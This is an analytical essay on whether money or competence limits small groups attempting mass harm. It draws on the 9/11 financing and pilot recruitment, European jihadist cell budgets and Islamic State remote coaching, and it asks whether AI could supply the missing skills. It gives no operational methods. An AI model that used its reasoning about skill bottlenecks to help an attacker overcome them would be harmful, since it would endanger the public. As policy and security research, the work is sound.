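# Money versus competence as the binding constraint on harm by small actors

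## Money, competence and what it means for one of them to be the limit

Small groups and lone individuals sometimes try to kill large numbers of people, and most of them fail. Scholars of terrorism explain these failures in two ways. One is that the attackers lack money, because weapons, laboratories and teams cost more than a few people can raise. The other is that they lack competence, so they can pay for what they need but cannot make it work. The explanation affects policy, since an official who blames money will watch bank transfers, while one who blames competence will watch specialists, teachers and training camps. It also affects how worrying capable AI is, because a chatbot may give attackers knowledge but does not give them money. For each failure, we therefore need to know whether the attacker lacked money or competence, and whether AI would relieve that shortage.

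The evidence comes from the September 11 attacks and later jihadist plots, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, the Nigerian insurgent group Boko Haram, lone attackers who consulted chatbots, laboratory trials with untrained volunteers, and criminals who use AI to break into computers.

### The terms

A small actor is an individual, a cell or a private group without a state's resources. Boko Haram fits this definition imperfectly, because it has at times held territory and governed the people in it.

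Plot cost is what attackers spend on one attack, excluding earlier spending on organisation and training. The usual estimate for the September 11 attacks, $400,000 to $500,000, is a plot cost, so it doesn't show how much al-Qaeda spent on becoming able to mount them. Access is the ability to obtain controlled or scarce materials, equipment or premises, whatever their price. A rich person without a licence may have no access.

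Competence is the knowledge, practical skill and organisation that people need to carry out a plan. These differ greatly in how easily someone can buy or copy them.

Explicit knowledge is easy to share because people can write it down and look it up, as with a manual, a wiring diagram or a recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or from a teacher, and that a written description does not convey. A welder can look up the right current and rod angle in a manual, but needs practice to develop a steady hand and an ear for an arc that is running too cold. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the same distinction in remarks that Global Security Newswire reported in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Growing bacteria, he said, takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". By his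 account, then, even following the recipe requires training.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks that most analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that nobody has yet written down. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* she distinguishes several kinds. Individuals build up personal skill over years, some of it unconscious, so a person may not know which of their habits makes an experiment work. Teams have knowledge that no single member holds, and it tends to be lost when they split up. Organisations also hold some in their customs. Her evidence comes from state weapons programmes, where facilities that had received full protocols and samples still could not reproduce a product until its original makers came to work alongside them. It is hard to see why a small actor would find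 the same transfer easier than a state did.

The third part of competence, organisation, is the ability to apply several people's knowledge to one plan. *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005), from the US policy institute RAND, divides this ability into four processes: acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing information and knowledge. A group can be good at one of these and bad at another. It may collect manuals that nobody understands, or have an expert whose knowledge never reaches the people doing the work and is lost to the group when the police arrest him.

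### A club with money and no welder

The binding constraint is the requirement that currently limits the result, so that adding more of anything else changes nothing. An aeroplane club makes the idea concrete. Suppose the club wants to build light aircraft with welded steel frames, and that each one takes £40,000 of parts and 300 hours of competent welding. The club has £80,000, twice what one aeroplane needs, and not a single member who can weld. If M is its money and W is the number of hours of competent welding it can call on, the number of aeroplanes it can finish is

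N = min(M / 40,000, W / 300) = min(2, 0) = 0.

If a donor gives the club another £80,000, it can finish min(4, 0) aeroplanes, which is still none. If instead a member takes evening classes and puts in 300 hours of sound welding, the club finishes one aeroplane, and with 600 hours it finishes two. Welding beyond 600 hours doesn't help, because the money for parts has run out. The limit has moved from skill to money, although the club's budget hasn't changed. If the club cannot get the use of a hangar at any price, access is the limit, and it builds nothing however much money and welding it has.

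The method of looking for the one limit that matters comes from development economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argues against giving poor countries long lists of reforms on the theory that any reform helps. It assigns each obstacle a number, λ (lambda), which measures how much welfare would rise if a government eased that obstacle slightly, leaving aside knock-on effects elsewhere, and it advises governments to start where λ is largest. In the club, λ for money is zero, and λ for welding is one three-hundredth of an aeroplane per hour until the money for parts runs out. The largest obstacle may not have the largest λ. In the paper's example, abolishing very high taxes on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for a country's growth if the country is short of worthwhile investments and not of savings.

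In their version, some constraints bind more than others. This fits real attackers better than the all-or-nothing formula for the club, because money and skill can sometimes substitute for each other. Adding money then has a small effect, and the size of that effect is the useful thing to compare.

One way to test whether money is the limit is to see how a group uses extra cash. Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, explains that money from abroad sets off an investment boom in a country short of capital, but goes into consumption in a country short of worthwhile investments. Similarly, if a violent group responds to a windfall with more or deadlier attacks, that suggests money was the limit, while spending it on property, salaries and publicity suggests something else was.

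Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, adapt the method to cases where the suspected shortage is skill, and stress that skill binds only when it is scarcer than the things it has to work with. They use four signs. If skill were the club's limit, the club would pay far above the going rate for a welder. Its progress would depend on the hours of welding and not on its bank balance. Its members would look for a way to avoid welding, perhaps by buying a kit that bolts together. And clubs that build wooden gliders would finish more aircraft than clubs that build in steel. Santos and Hani call this last sign "camels and hippos", because in a desert one expects to find the animal that needs little water. For attackers, the corresponding signs would be that groups court specialists, results change when a trained person arrives, groups seek outside coaching,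 and simple methods succeed more often than difficult ones.

None of these signs is proof. Rodrik concedes that such evidence is rarely decisive, even though he has national statistics to work with. The record of attacks is also biased. Groups too poor to begin leave few traces, so the known plots mostly involve people who had enough money to start, which makes money look less important than it is.

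### Why secrecy spoils the exchange

A real aeroplane club that lacked a welder would hire one. At £40 an hour, 300 hours of welding would cost £12,000, bringing the total for the aeroplane to £52,000 and leaving the club with £28,000. In lawful activities, money usually buys competence, so a shortage of skill becomes another item in the budget. The club can advertise, ask for certificates, ring a former employer and sue if the work is bad, and it can hire a welder who has no interest in aeroplanes.

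A group planning mass harm has none of this. Suppose the club had to keep its aeroplane secret and approach welders one at a time. Say that one welder in twenty would agree, one in twenty would report the club, and the rest would decline and keep quiet. The chance of a yes before anyone reports the club is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05), or one half. If the design needs three specialists, the chance of recruiting all of them safely is one in eight. If the club offered enough money to double the number who would agree, the chance would rise to two in three for one specialist and about 30 per cent for three. These numbers are invented, and a very large offer might itself make people suspicious, but with other numbers too, money improves the odds without removing the danger, and each further specialist increases the danger.

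The real pool of recruits is probably worse. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) observes that few people are willing to become terrorists, even in populations that believe deeply in the cause, and that every new recruit brings a security risk. As far as anyone can tell, people with the relevant training are no more inclined to violence than others. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, and biological attacks remain extremely rare.

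A group that recruits a specialist still has to manage him. Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton, treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which leaders must delegate work to people they cannot fully watch. In his model, each member gives some weight to the cause and the rest to pay. A lawful firm can employ someone who cares only about pay because it can check his work. Ordinary organisations audit their staff, offer terms that appeal only to people who want what the employer wants, and hold back part of the pay until the job is done. *Terrorist Organizations' Vulnerabilities and Inefficiencies*, by Shapiro, shows how these tools compromise a secret group's cover when leaders use them on the middlemen who handle its funds. Audits and conditional pay need messages and records, and a member whom the leaders punish may go to the police. If leaders tie members more closely to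 one another so that they lose more by cheating, one arrest exposes more people. Shapiro later wrote a book about this trade-off between control and security, *The Terrorist's Dilemma*.

He raises an objection to his own account. People with scarce skills have better options elsewhere, so those who join may be more committed than the foot soldiers and need less watching. That may well be true, but it also implies that money alone will not attract many skilled people.

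There is some evidence that the management problem occurs in practice. Shapiro and Siegel read all ninety memoirs they could find in which members of violent covert groups, from the 1880s onwards, described what individuals did inside them. Fifty-seven report serious trouble between leaders and members whose aims differed. Twenty-five describe record-keeping that could have helped the authorities to capture people or disrupt the group. The sample is skewed because few Islamist militants write memoirs. But Shapiro and Siegel argue that memoirists will, if anything, have left such things out, because they want to look good and know that paperwork bores readers.

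Secrecy also slows learning among a group's existing members. In her article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a weapons programme's success depends heavily on how its managers organise the work, and that hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge inside it. In her 2015 book of the same title, she makes the stronger claim that such programmes rarely achieve the expected results, however large the investment.

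Criminals do hire each other, but on a small scale. Reuter (1983), in *Organization of Illegal Markets*, found that illegal trades consist mostly of small, short-lived enterprises, because the police may intervene and no court will enforce a contract. Those trades have repeat customers, so a seller's reputation can partly substitute for a contract. A group that needs a specialist only once, for something monstrous, has less to offer. So it seems fair to say that secret groups are bad at turning money into skill, but not that they cannot do it.

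### What AI might change

If small actors are limited by the difficulty of recruiting skilled people, AI could matter a great deal, because it might let them buy competence directly. This possibility still needs testing. If it is true, the buyer would not have to find a willing specialist, judge his loyalty, outbid his other employers or worry about what he might tell the police. That would separate ability from motive, and a small budget would go much further than it used to.

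Researchers measure this as uplift: how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet and other ordinary sources alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio,

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without it).

If 20 per cent of one group finish a task and 60 per cent of a comparable group finish it with AI, U is 3. If nobody could do the task without AI, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning sign in itself. Novices, people with no practical training in the field, matter most in such a test. But uplift on one task does not necessarily relieve the binding constraint. A model could raise the aeroplane club's knowledge of metallurgy from nothing to expert level, an infinite uplift, and the club would still have no aeroplane until someone learned to weld by practice.

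Ouagrham-Gormley argues, roughly, that AI does not remove the need for skill. Instructions from a model are explicit knowledge, however detailed they are. A novice cannot tell when they are wrong, and even correct instructions must be adapted to local equipment and conditions, which takes experience the novice lacks. She does allow that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk. Much depends on how large that portion is, and on whether a model can do what a colleague does in those conversations. Current systems interpret images as well as text, so a learner could at least show one a photograph of a bad weld and ask what went wrong. That is more help than a manual gives, though a teacher could also take hold of the torch.

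Buying help from a machine also doesn't remove the need to trust someone. A company usually runs the model and has safeguards, the measures an AI developer takes to stop its model from helping with harmful acts. A user who explains his purpose to a commercial chatbot is disclosing it to a third party, as he would be if he explained it to a welder. How well safeguards work may vary between companies and from year to year.

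Whether skill is the limit probably also depends on the task. In physical work, the user still has to do what the model describes. When the whole job is done on a computer, the model can do the work itself instead of teaching the user how, so the user's lack of skill may stop mattering.

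## September 11: what half a million dollars bought

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the jihadist organisation that Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. Those who think mass harm is cheap usually begin with this attack, because it cost al-Qaeda no more than about half a million dollars. That estimate is sound as far as anyone can tell, but people often read too much into it. The history of the plot suggests that al-Qaeda had more trouble finding pilots than finding money.

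### How the staff reached the figure

*The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* estimates that the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000. It is an appendix to a study of terrorist finance by the staff of the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president created in 2002 to investigate the attacks. The staff worked from bank statements, transfer records, the FBI's spreadsheets and interviews, and reports of what captured plotters had told interrogators. The commissioners did not formally approve the staff's text, but they give the same range in their own report.

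The bank records are the firmest evidence of what the plot cost. About $300,000 went into the hijackers' accounts in the United States. Helpers abroad wired about $130,000 of it, mostly from Dubai. A nephew of the plot's organiser, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, worked there for a computer wholesaler and kept the plot's cash in a laundry bag at home. The rest of the $300,000 was cash and traveller's cheques that the hijackers carried in, or money they drew from foreign accounts with bank cards. In the last days before the attacks they sent about $26,000 back to a helper in the United Arab Emirates. They also tried to return nearly $10,000 more, which the FBI intercepted after the attacks. They spent a little over $270,000 in the United States.

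The staff added at least $50,000 to this for Zacarias Moussaoui, whom al-Qaeda sent to America as another possible pilot and who took no part in the hijackings. He had declared $35,000 to customs on arrival and later received $14,000 by wire. This brings the reasonably well documented spending to about $320,000. The remaining $80,000 to $180,000 of their estimate covers travel to obtain passports and visas, flights to the United States, and the expenses of the organisers, their helpers and recruits who dropped out. The staff had only fragments and unconfirmed reports for many of these costs, and they say their estimate is rough. In detention, Mohammed put the cost at about $400,000, apparently excluding Moussaoui.

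The total would miss any cash the hijackers never put in a bank, but it may count some money twice, because they sometimes withdrew large sums and then made large deposits. A senior FBI official told a Senate committee in 2003 that the men had spent another $200,000 to $300,000 in cash. The staff found that the FBI personnel who knew the case best all disagreed, and that the bureau had never done any analysis to support the claim. Even if he had been right, the total would have been between $600,000 and $800,000, which would hardly change the argument about what it shows.

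### What the money paid for

Most of the hijackers' spending went on flying lessons, rent, food, cars, insurance and air travel. The staff do not list weapons or explosives among the main expenses. The plot cost so little partly because the aircraft and fuel that did the damage belonged to the airlines, and the attackers paid only for tickets to get aboard. A group that has to make its own weapon cannot count on the same saving.

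The transfers raised no alarm at the time. The largest, $70,000 in September 2000, displeased Mohammed because he thought it would alert the security services, but his nephew was unconcerned because Dubai computer companies often moved such amounts. In the United States the hijackers opened accounts in their own names and, like many customers, made occasional large deposits and many small withdrawals. In June 2001 a Florida bank became suspicious of a cheque for $2,180 because the signature did not seem to match and the customer's documents showed different addresses. The manager warned other branches about possible fraud. But before the attacks no bank filed a suspicious activity report, the form American banks use to tell the government about dubious transactions, and the staff think that, even with hindsight, none should have.

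Bank controls at the time looked mainly for drug money and large frauds. *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, the full study to which the appendix belongs, says these controls could not have detected payments as routine as these. Later jihadist plots cost far less, and people still dispute whether financial controls can catch such small sums.

Moving the money took very little skill, no more than an ordinary foreign student would have. When two of the pilots opened a joint account in Florida, the teller spent about an hour explaining how to wire money. The plotters also left a paper trail that the FBI followed without great difficulty once it knew whom to look for. Several of the trainees found flying harder.

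### What the staff left out

The estimate includes nothing for al-Qaeda's training camps in Afghanistan, where it selected and trained the hijackers, because the staff reasoned that the camps would have existed without the plot. They accept that training these particular men added to the plot's cost, but write that any estimate of the extra amount "would be little more than a guess". The figure is therefore close to a marginal cost, the cost of one more attack to an organisation that already had camps, instructors, leaders and volunteers.

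Other people had paid for some of the competence the plot used. Three of the four pilots had been students in Germany. Ziad Jarrah's parents supported him there, and the Emirati military paid for Marwan al-Shehhi's studies. The staff found no al-Qaeda money going to the Hamburg group before late 1999. The fourth pilot, Hani Hanjour, had learned to fly in the 1990s, before he joined the plot. An accounting of the attack would not include this education and training, but a group starting from nothing would have to get them somehow.

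*Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money*, another chapter of the 9/11 Commission staff's study, gives the CIA's estimate that al-Qaeda needed about $30 million a year to sustain its activities before the attacks. Between $10 million and $20 million of this went to the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan and gave al-Qaeda a safe haven, and some of the rest paid for camps, salaries and arms. Nearly all the money came from donations, some of which the donors had meant for charity. Bin Laden had received about $1 million a year until 1993 or 1994, when the Saudi government froze the proceeds of his share in the family company, but American officials had long believed that he was funding al-Qaeda from an inheritance of some $300 million. That mistake is one reason to treat the $30 million estimate with some caution. Another is that even after the attacks the intelligence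 agencies could not estimate al-Qaeda's total income.

The plotters spent their half million over nearly two years, in which al-Qaeda would have spent about $60 million. The plot therefore took something like 0.7 or 0.8 per cent of the budget. To see how much the answer depends on what one counts, let m be the plot cost, F everything al-Qaeda spent in those two years, and s the share of F that the plot really depended on. The full cost is then

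T = m + sF.

If m is $450,000 and F is $60 million, attributing 0.75 per cent of F to the plot doubles the cost of the attack to $900,000, and attributing 5 per cent brings it to $3.45 million. Nobody knows the true share, s. The payments to the Taliban arguably belong in it, because without the haven there would have been no camps, though one could object that the camps trained many men who had nothing to do with this plot. Both arguments have merit, so the full cost has no single correct value. The staff's figures for other operations, such as roughly $10,000 for the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, have the same problem because they also exclude recruitment and training.

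### The pilots

Mohammed proposed an attack with hijacked aircraft, and in the spring of 1999 bin Laden agreed to support it and chose four men. Two were Yemenis, and Mohammed soon realised that they would not get American visas as easily as Saudis did, so he planned to use them in Asia instead. The other two, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were Saudis who had fought in Bosnia and already held American visas.

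Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar reached California in January 2000 with orders to learn English and then to fly. In *The Attack Looms*, a chapter of its report, the 9/11 Commission judges that the pair had no qualifications for the task beyond their devotion to bin Laden, their experience as fighters and their ability to get visas. Neither spoke much English, if any, and bilingual friends tutored them without success. At a San Diego flying club they said they wanted to train on jets straight away, and the pilot they spoke to concluded they were either joking or dreaming. By the end of May they had given up. In June Mihdhar went home to Yemen, where his first child had just been born, without asking Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. Mohammed was furious and wanted to drop him from the plot, but bin Laden overruled him. The quarrel resembles the trouble between leaders and members that Shapiro and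 Siegel found in the memoirs of earlier militants.

Lack of money probably did not hold Hazmi and Mihdhar back. Their cash may have been running low in April, when Mohammed's nephew wired them $5,000, but the commissioners attribute their failure to language. More money could have bought more lessons, but they were getting very little from the lessons they had.

By then al-Qaeda had found better candidates. Late in 1999 Mohamed Atta, Shehhi, Jarrah and Ramzi Binalshibh, who had been living as students in Hamburg, arrived in Afghanistan hoping to train for the war in Chechnya. Bin Laden recruited them almost at once and made Atta the leader of the operation, before al-Qaeda had tested any of them thoroughly in its camps. The 9/11 Commission (2004) infers from this haste that bin Laden and his senior lieutenant, Mohammed Atef, already knew what Hazmi and Mihdhar lacked, and saw that the Hamburg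 men had the necessary technical skill and knowledge. No captured leader seems to have confirmed this, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

With these recruits, money did buy competence. Between June and September 2000 Mohammed's nephew sent Atta and Shehhi $114,500, and they paid for their flight training in Florida mainly from such transfers. They passed the private pilot's test by mid-August, failed an instrument flying exam in October, and earned their instrument certificates in November and commercial licences in December. Jarrah trained at another Florida school, and by the end of the year all three were practising on simulators of large jets.

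A secret group usually cannot hire specialists safely, but flying schools legally sell lessons to the public, and Atta's instructors had to agree only to teach a student. Hazmi and Mihdhar bought lessons in the same market but did not learn to fly. The difference between the two pairs seems to have been education and experience of the West, neither of which al-Qaeda had paid for. Four men are a small sample, though, and they also differed in temperament.

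Binalshibh had sent a deposit to Jarrah's flight school in Florida, but American officials refused all four of his visa applications, chiefly because they suspected he meant to settle in the country. A larger budget would not have got him a visa, and he became the plot's coordinator instead.

Al-Qaeda therefore needed another pilot, and it found one in its own camps. Hanjour had trained in Arizona and received an American commercial pilot's certificate in April 1999, but the civil aviation school in Jeddah reportedly rejected him when he returned to Saudi Arabia. By the spring of 2000 he was in Afghanistan. Recruits there filled in a form about their education and work, and Hanjour had mentioned his pilot training. After a few weeks, bin Laden or Atef apparently noticed this and sent him to Mohammed.

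Al-Qaeda was lucky that a trained pilot volunteered at the right moment, but that luck depended on the camps. The men there had already come to al-Qaeda and declared their sympathies, so its leaders could look among them for useful skills without approaching strangers. The cost of the plot does not include this advantage, and it is hard to see how a small cell could have bought it for half a million dollars, or even several times as much.

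Hanjour was not a good pilot. When he took refresher training in Arizona, an instructor advised him to stop because his English was poor, and his instructor on a Boeing 737 simulator thought his work was well below standard. He still finished the initial simulator course in March 2001, and in September he flew a plane into the Pentagon. His case weakens the argument that attacks fail for lack of skill, since the plot needed only four men who could fly tolerably well. Even so, al-Qaeda took from the spring of 1999 to December 2000 to get four such men into the United States.

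The remaining hijackers, whose job was to seize the cockpits and control the passengers, needed less education. Most were unemployed and had not gone beyond secondary school. Al-Qaeda had a surplus of volunteers for this role. Bin Laden apparently chose at least nine other Saudis who never took part, because they backed out, had trouble with travel documents or lost the leaders' confidence. Mohammed said the plan had called for 25 or 26 hijackers. A small cell would probably have had nobody left after losing nine people.

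### Was it cheap?

*Terror on a Budget*, written for the American magazine Reason during one of the Commission's hearings, singled out "just how little the 9/11 attacks cost bin Laden" as the most interesting news of the morning. It also quotes the $30 million budget, which makes half a million dollars look trivial. A reader could easily conclude that half a million dollars is all anyone needs to kill thousands of people.

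The attack was cheap for al-Qaeda, and money does not seem to have been the binding constraint on the plot. The hijackers finished with money left over. Al-Qaeda spent its donations about as fast as they arrived, yet the 9/11 Commission staff knew of no attack that a shortage of cash had interrupted. Its finance chief, a notorious miser, once refused $1,500 for a trip to get visas for the hijackers, but bin Laden overruled him. Al-Qaeda could have paid for another such attack with 1 or 2 per cent of one year's budget, which suggests that a lack of money was not limiting the number of attacks. In the notation of *Growth Diagnostics*, λ, the gain from relaxing a constraint, was close to zero for money in 2000 but large for one more competent pilot with a visa.

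Mohammed's own history suggests that the attack would not have been cheap for anybody else. He told interrogators that he had been thinking about aircraft as weapons as early as 1995, but he joined al-Qaeda only in late 1998 or 1999. He presented himself as an entrepreneur looking for venture capital and people, who could have taken his idea to any comparable organisation. The 9/11 Commission doubts this, noting that he never named another group that could supply "a cadre of trained operatives willing to die". Its list of what such an operation requires includes the ability to raise and move money, but also capable leaders, communications, intelligence about the target, the means to move people, and a system for recruiting, vetting and training them. The list is the commissioners' reconstruction, not an al-Qaeda document, but the history of the pilots supports the importance of recruiting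 and training.

The commissioners accept that Mohammed needed al-Qaeda's money as well as its people. For one man with a plan and no organisation, $400,000 is a lot of money, so in 1995 he may have been short of both money and people.

Money also helped to build al-Qaeda. Its donors paid for the haven, the camps and the salaries year after year, and that spending did turn into competence, which is a reasonable objection to treating September 11 as a simple victory of skill over money. But al-Qaeda's early history complicates the objection. When bin Laden moved to Afghanistan in 1996 he had practically nothing, because the Sudanese government had apparently seized his assets in Sudan. He recovered by going back to wealthy Saudis he knew from the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. His reputation and connections brought in the money that paid for the camps, and the camps attracted and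 trained the recruits. Asking whether money or competence came first is not very useful for an organisation that had been growing for a decade.

Al-Qaeda was not a typical small actor, since it had training camps, airfields and a government that sheltered it. A cell with the same half a million dollars and none of these things could have paid for the flying lessons and plane tickets, but it would still have needed to find four people who could learn to fly, could enter the United States and were willing to die.

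## Jihadist cells, 1994 to today: small budgets, weak skills and remote coaching

The jihadist cells that have plotted attacks in Western Europe since the 1990s are closer to the ordinary small actor than al-Qaeda was. Most had a few members and a few thousand dollars, and many members had jobs. The best evidence on their money is Emilie Oftedal's *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, 2015), which reconstructs the income and spending of 40 cells. Most of them could afford the attack they planned, and most still failed to carry it out.

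### Forty cells and what they spent

Oftedal started from two chronologies by her colleague Petter Nesser, who counted 123 jihadist plots by 110 cells in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nesser graded each plot by whether it had known perpetrators, an identified target and solid evidence such as bomb materials or a suicide note. Oftedal kept only the best-documented grade, 49 plots by 40 cells, and searched court papers and press reports for what each cell earned, moved and spent. These cells had gone far enough to need money, and the sample mostly leaves out groups that gave up early, perhaps because they were poor.

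Thirty of the 40 cells spent less than $10,000, which is under a fortieth of the usual estimate of what the September 11 attacks cost. Twenty of them spent at least $1,000, seven spent less, and police stopped the other three before they had spent anything. Of the remaining ten cells, five spent between $10,000 and $20,000, three spent more, and Oftedal could not estimate the spending of two.

Her estimates include travel, training, weapons, vehicles and rented premises, but not food and lodging. For plots that police broke up, she counted only what the cell had already spent, so some figures are low. Dhiren Barot, who led a British cell that police arrested in 2004, had spent less than $10,000 but had budgeted £70,000 (about $128,000) for just one of his planned attacks. Cells also used training camps and propaganda that larger organisations had paid for, as the September 11 hijackers did.

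The money came mostly from everyday sources, and Oftedal calls the cells' finances "remarkably ordinary". In 58 per cent of cells, members used their own wages, benefits or savings. Theft and robbery brought in money for 28 per cent, as did illegal trade. Nineteen cells, almost half, paid for everything themselves, 17 combined their own income with outside help, and only two depended wholly on others. Ten had support from an international organisation such as al-Qaeda. That count may be too high, because it includes cases, such as the 2001 shoe-bomb plot against an airliner, where she found evidence of contact and training but no record of a payment.

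Self-financing became more common. None of the cells from 1994 to 2001 paid for everything themselves, but 44 per cent did from 2002 to 2007 and 61 per cent from 2008 to 2013. The earliest group had only five cells, so the trend is less certain than the percentages suggest.

### Madrid and London

On 11 March 2004, ten bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people and wounded about 1,800. Early estimates put the cost at $10,000. Other writers have put it below $50,000, and Spanish officials later concluded that it was more than $60,000. The cost is hard to estimate partly because the cell, which lived mainly off drug dealing, bartered for its explosives with a car and drugs worth about $55,000. That sum is close to the gap between the lowest and highest estimates, so the low figure may have counted only cash, though Oftedal does not say so.

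The Madrid cell had access that most cells lack, because its members already knew criminals. Someone with $60,000 but no such contacts would not have known whom to ask. For cells that raised money through crime, getting the money also took competence. Oftedal found that these cells mostly had members with criminal pasts, and she thinks this is because profitable crime takes contacts and know-how.

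On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The official British estimate of the cost, £7,000 to £8,000 ($13,000 to $15,000), is little disputed. The source of the money was less certain. The bombers had wages, a bank loan and credit cards, but the press reported that one of them, Shehzad Tanweer, had left £121,000 of unexplained origin. Police were reportedly satisfied that no terrorist organisation had paid it, and thought a relative might have been trying to evade tax. British officials concluded that the group had funded itself. They were less sure whether it had acquired its skills without help, because Tanweer and the group's leader, Mohammad Sidique Khan, had been to Pakistan and may have trained there.

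Two weeks later, another group tried to copy the attack on London's transport system. Oftedal estimates that the group spent $5,000 to $10,000, including travel and training in Pakistan and Somalia. Its bombs failed to explode. Both groups had modest budgets and some experience abroad, and a difference of a few thousand dollars is very unlikely to explain why one killed 52 people and the other killed nobody.

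### What held the cells back

The cell that attacked London and Glasgow in 2007 is a clearer case of money without competence. Its members were Bilal Abdulla, a junior doctor in Scotland, and Kafeel Ahmed, an Indian engineer studying for a doctorate. They left two car bombs in London, which did not explode despite repeated attempts to set them off. The next day they drove another car into the terminal at Glasgow airport, where it caught fire but did not explode. Ahmed died of his burns, and nobody else was killed.

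Oftedal puts the cost at about £7,000 to £8,000, most of it from Abdulla's salary and savings. A colleague, whom a jury later acquitted of any part in the plot, had also given him £1,300. The men bought five used cars, more than they managed to use. They were short of cash at times, but even with the cars, a house, the materials and their degrees, they could not make the bombs work. A training camp might have helped, and more money could have paid for the journey, but there is no sign that they didn't go to one because they couldn't afford the fare.

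Michael Kenney, an American political scientist, found the same weakness in militants across Britain and Spain. In *"Dumb" Yet Deadly* (2010), he distinguishes techne, the technical knowledge a manual can convey, from mētis, the practical judgement people develop by doing something repeatedly in a particular place, a distinction close to that between explicit and tacit knowledge. He argues that many militants had some techne but little mētis, and that even the men behind the Madrid and London attacks were careless about secrecy. In *Beyond the Internet*, also from 2010, he argues that online manuals are a poor substitute for practice. His evidence leans towards people the police caught, who may be clumsier than the rest, and the Madrid and London attackers killed many people despite their carelessness.

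There is also evidence that money was a limit. Oftedal found explicit references to money trouble in almost a third of the cases. Several members of a network that planned to attack the American embassy in Paris in 2001 could not afford to travel to Afghanistan for training, so their lack of money led directly to a lack of skill. Saajid Badat, a British recruit to the shoe-bomb plot, claimed that he agreed to carry the bomb home only because al-Qaeda paid for his ticket. Some of these men may have used poverty as an excuse.

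In other cases, a lack of money reduced the size of attacks. The men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 could not afford the larger bomb they wanted. Documents that the authorities found at a hideout in the Philippines in 2006 indicated that Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian jihadist group, had dropped plans for bigger attacks in Manila and for a chemical factory because it lacked funds. It may also have lacked the skills to run the factory.

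The low cost of European plots does not prove that the cells had plenty of money, because a cell with only $500 will plan an attack it can afford. In Oftedal's sample, six of the seven plots that cost under $1,000 were self-financed, but none of the three that cost more than $20,000 were. Lack of money may not stop a cell from attacking, but it can determine whether the cell uses knives or bombs.

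Some cells had more money than they could use. In 2011 a group in Birmingham collected over £13,000 on the streets in the name of a charity, kept most of it, and lost £9,000 on currency trading. Police arrested its members before they could attack. In 2010 police in Sweden and Denmark arrested four men who were planning to storm a newspaper office in Copenhagen. One of them was carrying $20,000 in hundred-dollar notes, although the whole plot had probably cost less than $10,000. The security services had been watching the group for months. Rodrik's test, which looks at how people use a windfall, suggests that neither group was short of money.

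Self-financed cells carried out 53 per cent of their plots (about ten of 19), against 21 per cent (four of 19) for cells with outside support. Self-financed cells were usually smaller, planned simpler attacks and had fewer links to people the police already knew, so the gap does not show that outside money harms a plot. A plot counts as carried out if the cell launched its attack, even if the attack failed, as in Glasgow.

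Support from abroad mostly went to cells with a member who had trained or fought in a foreign conflict. Nine of the ten cells that received help from an international organisation had such a member, and only one of the 12 cells without one received any. Oftedal suggests that training camps let leaders judge recruits and hand them cash. The same contacts therefore provided both money and skill, and probably also drew police attention to the cell.

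### Coaching at a distance

From about 2014, the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then controlled large parts of Syria and Iraq, tried to help recruits without bringing them to a camp. Some of its members, such as the British hacker Junaid Hussain and the Frenchman Rachid Kassim, looked for sympathisers on social media, moved the conversation to encrypted messages, and encouraged and advised them. Researchers call them remote or virtual planners. Their work was a test, before chatbots, of whether online advice can make up for a lack of training.

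Remote coaching was common. Nesser and colleagues (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, counted 38 plots in Europe with links to the Islamic State between 2014 and October 2016. In 19 of them, the plotters had received online instructions from Islamic State members. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, counted 38 plots in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017 and found contact with a remote planner in at least eight.

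The coached plots did not do especially well. Most of those in the United States ended in arrests, and some of the recruits were also confiding in informants. In May 2015 two gunmen who had been in touch with Hussain attacked an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas, and wounded a security guard before police shot them dead. The deadliest American attacks of the period, in San Bernardino (14 killed) and Orlando (49 killed), had no known remote planner.

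In France, two men in contact with Kassim murdered a priest in Normandy in July 2016. That September, women he had advised left a car full of gas cylinders near Notre-Dame in Paris but failed to set it alight. By contrast, the man who killed 86 people by driving a lorry into a crowd in Nice in July 2016 had no known coach. The Islamic State's deadliest attack in Europe, in Paris in November 2015, killed 130 people. Several of the attackers had been with the group in Syria.

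These few well-known attacks cannot establish success rates. The number of deaths depends on guns and crowds as well as skill, and the people who accepted coaching may already have been less capable. Messages to a planner also leave evidence, so investigators are more likely to learn of a coached plot that fails than of an uncoached one that fails. Even so, these cases show little sign that remote advice turned novices into skilled attackers. It probably did more to encourage them and help them settle on a target.

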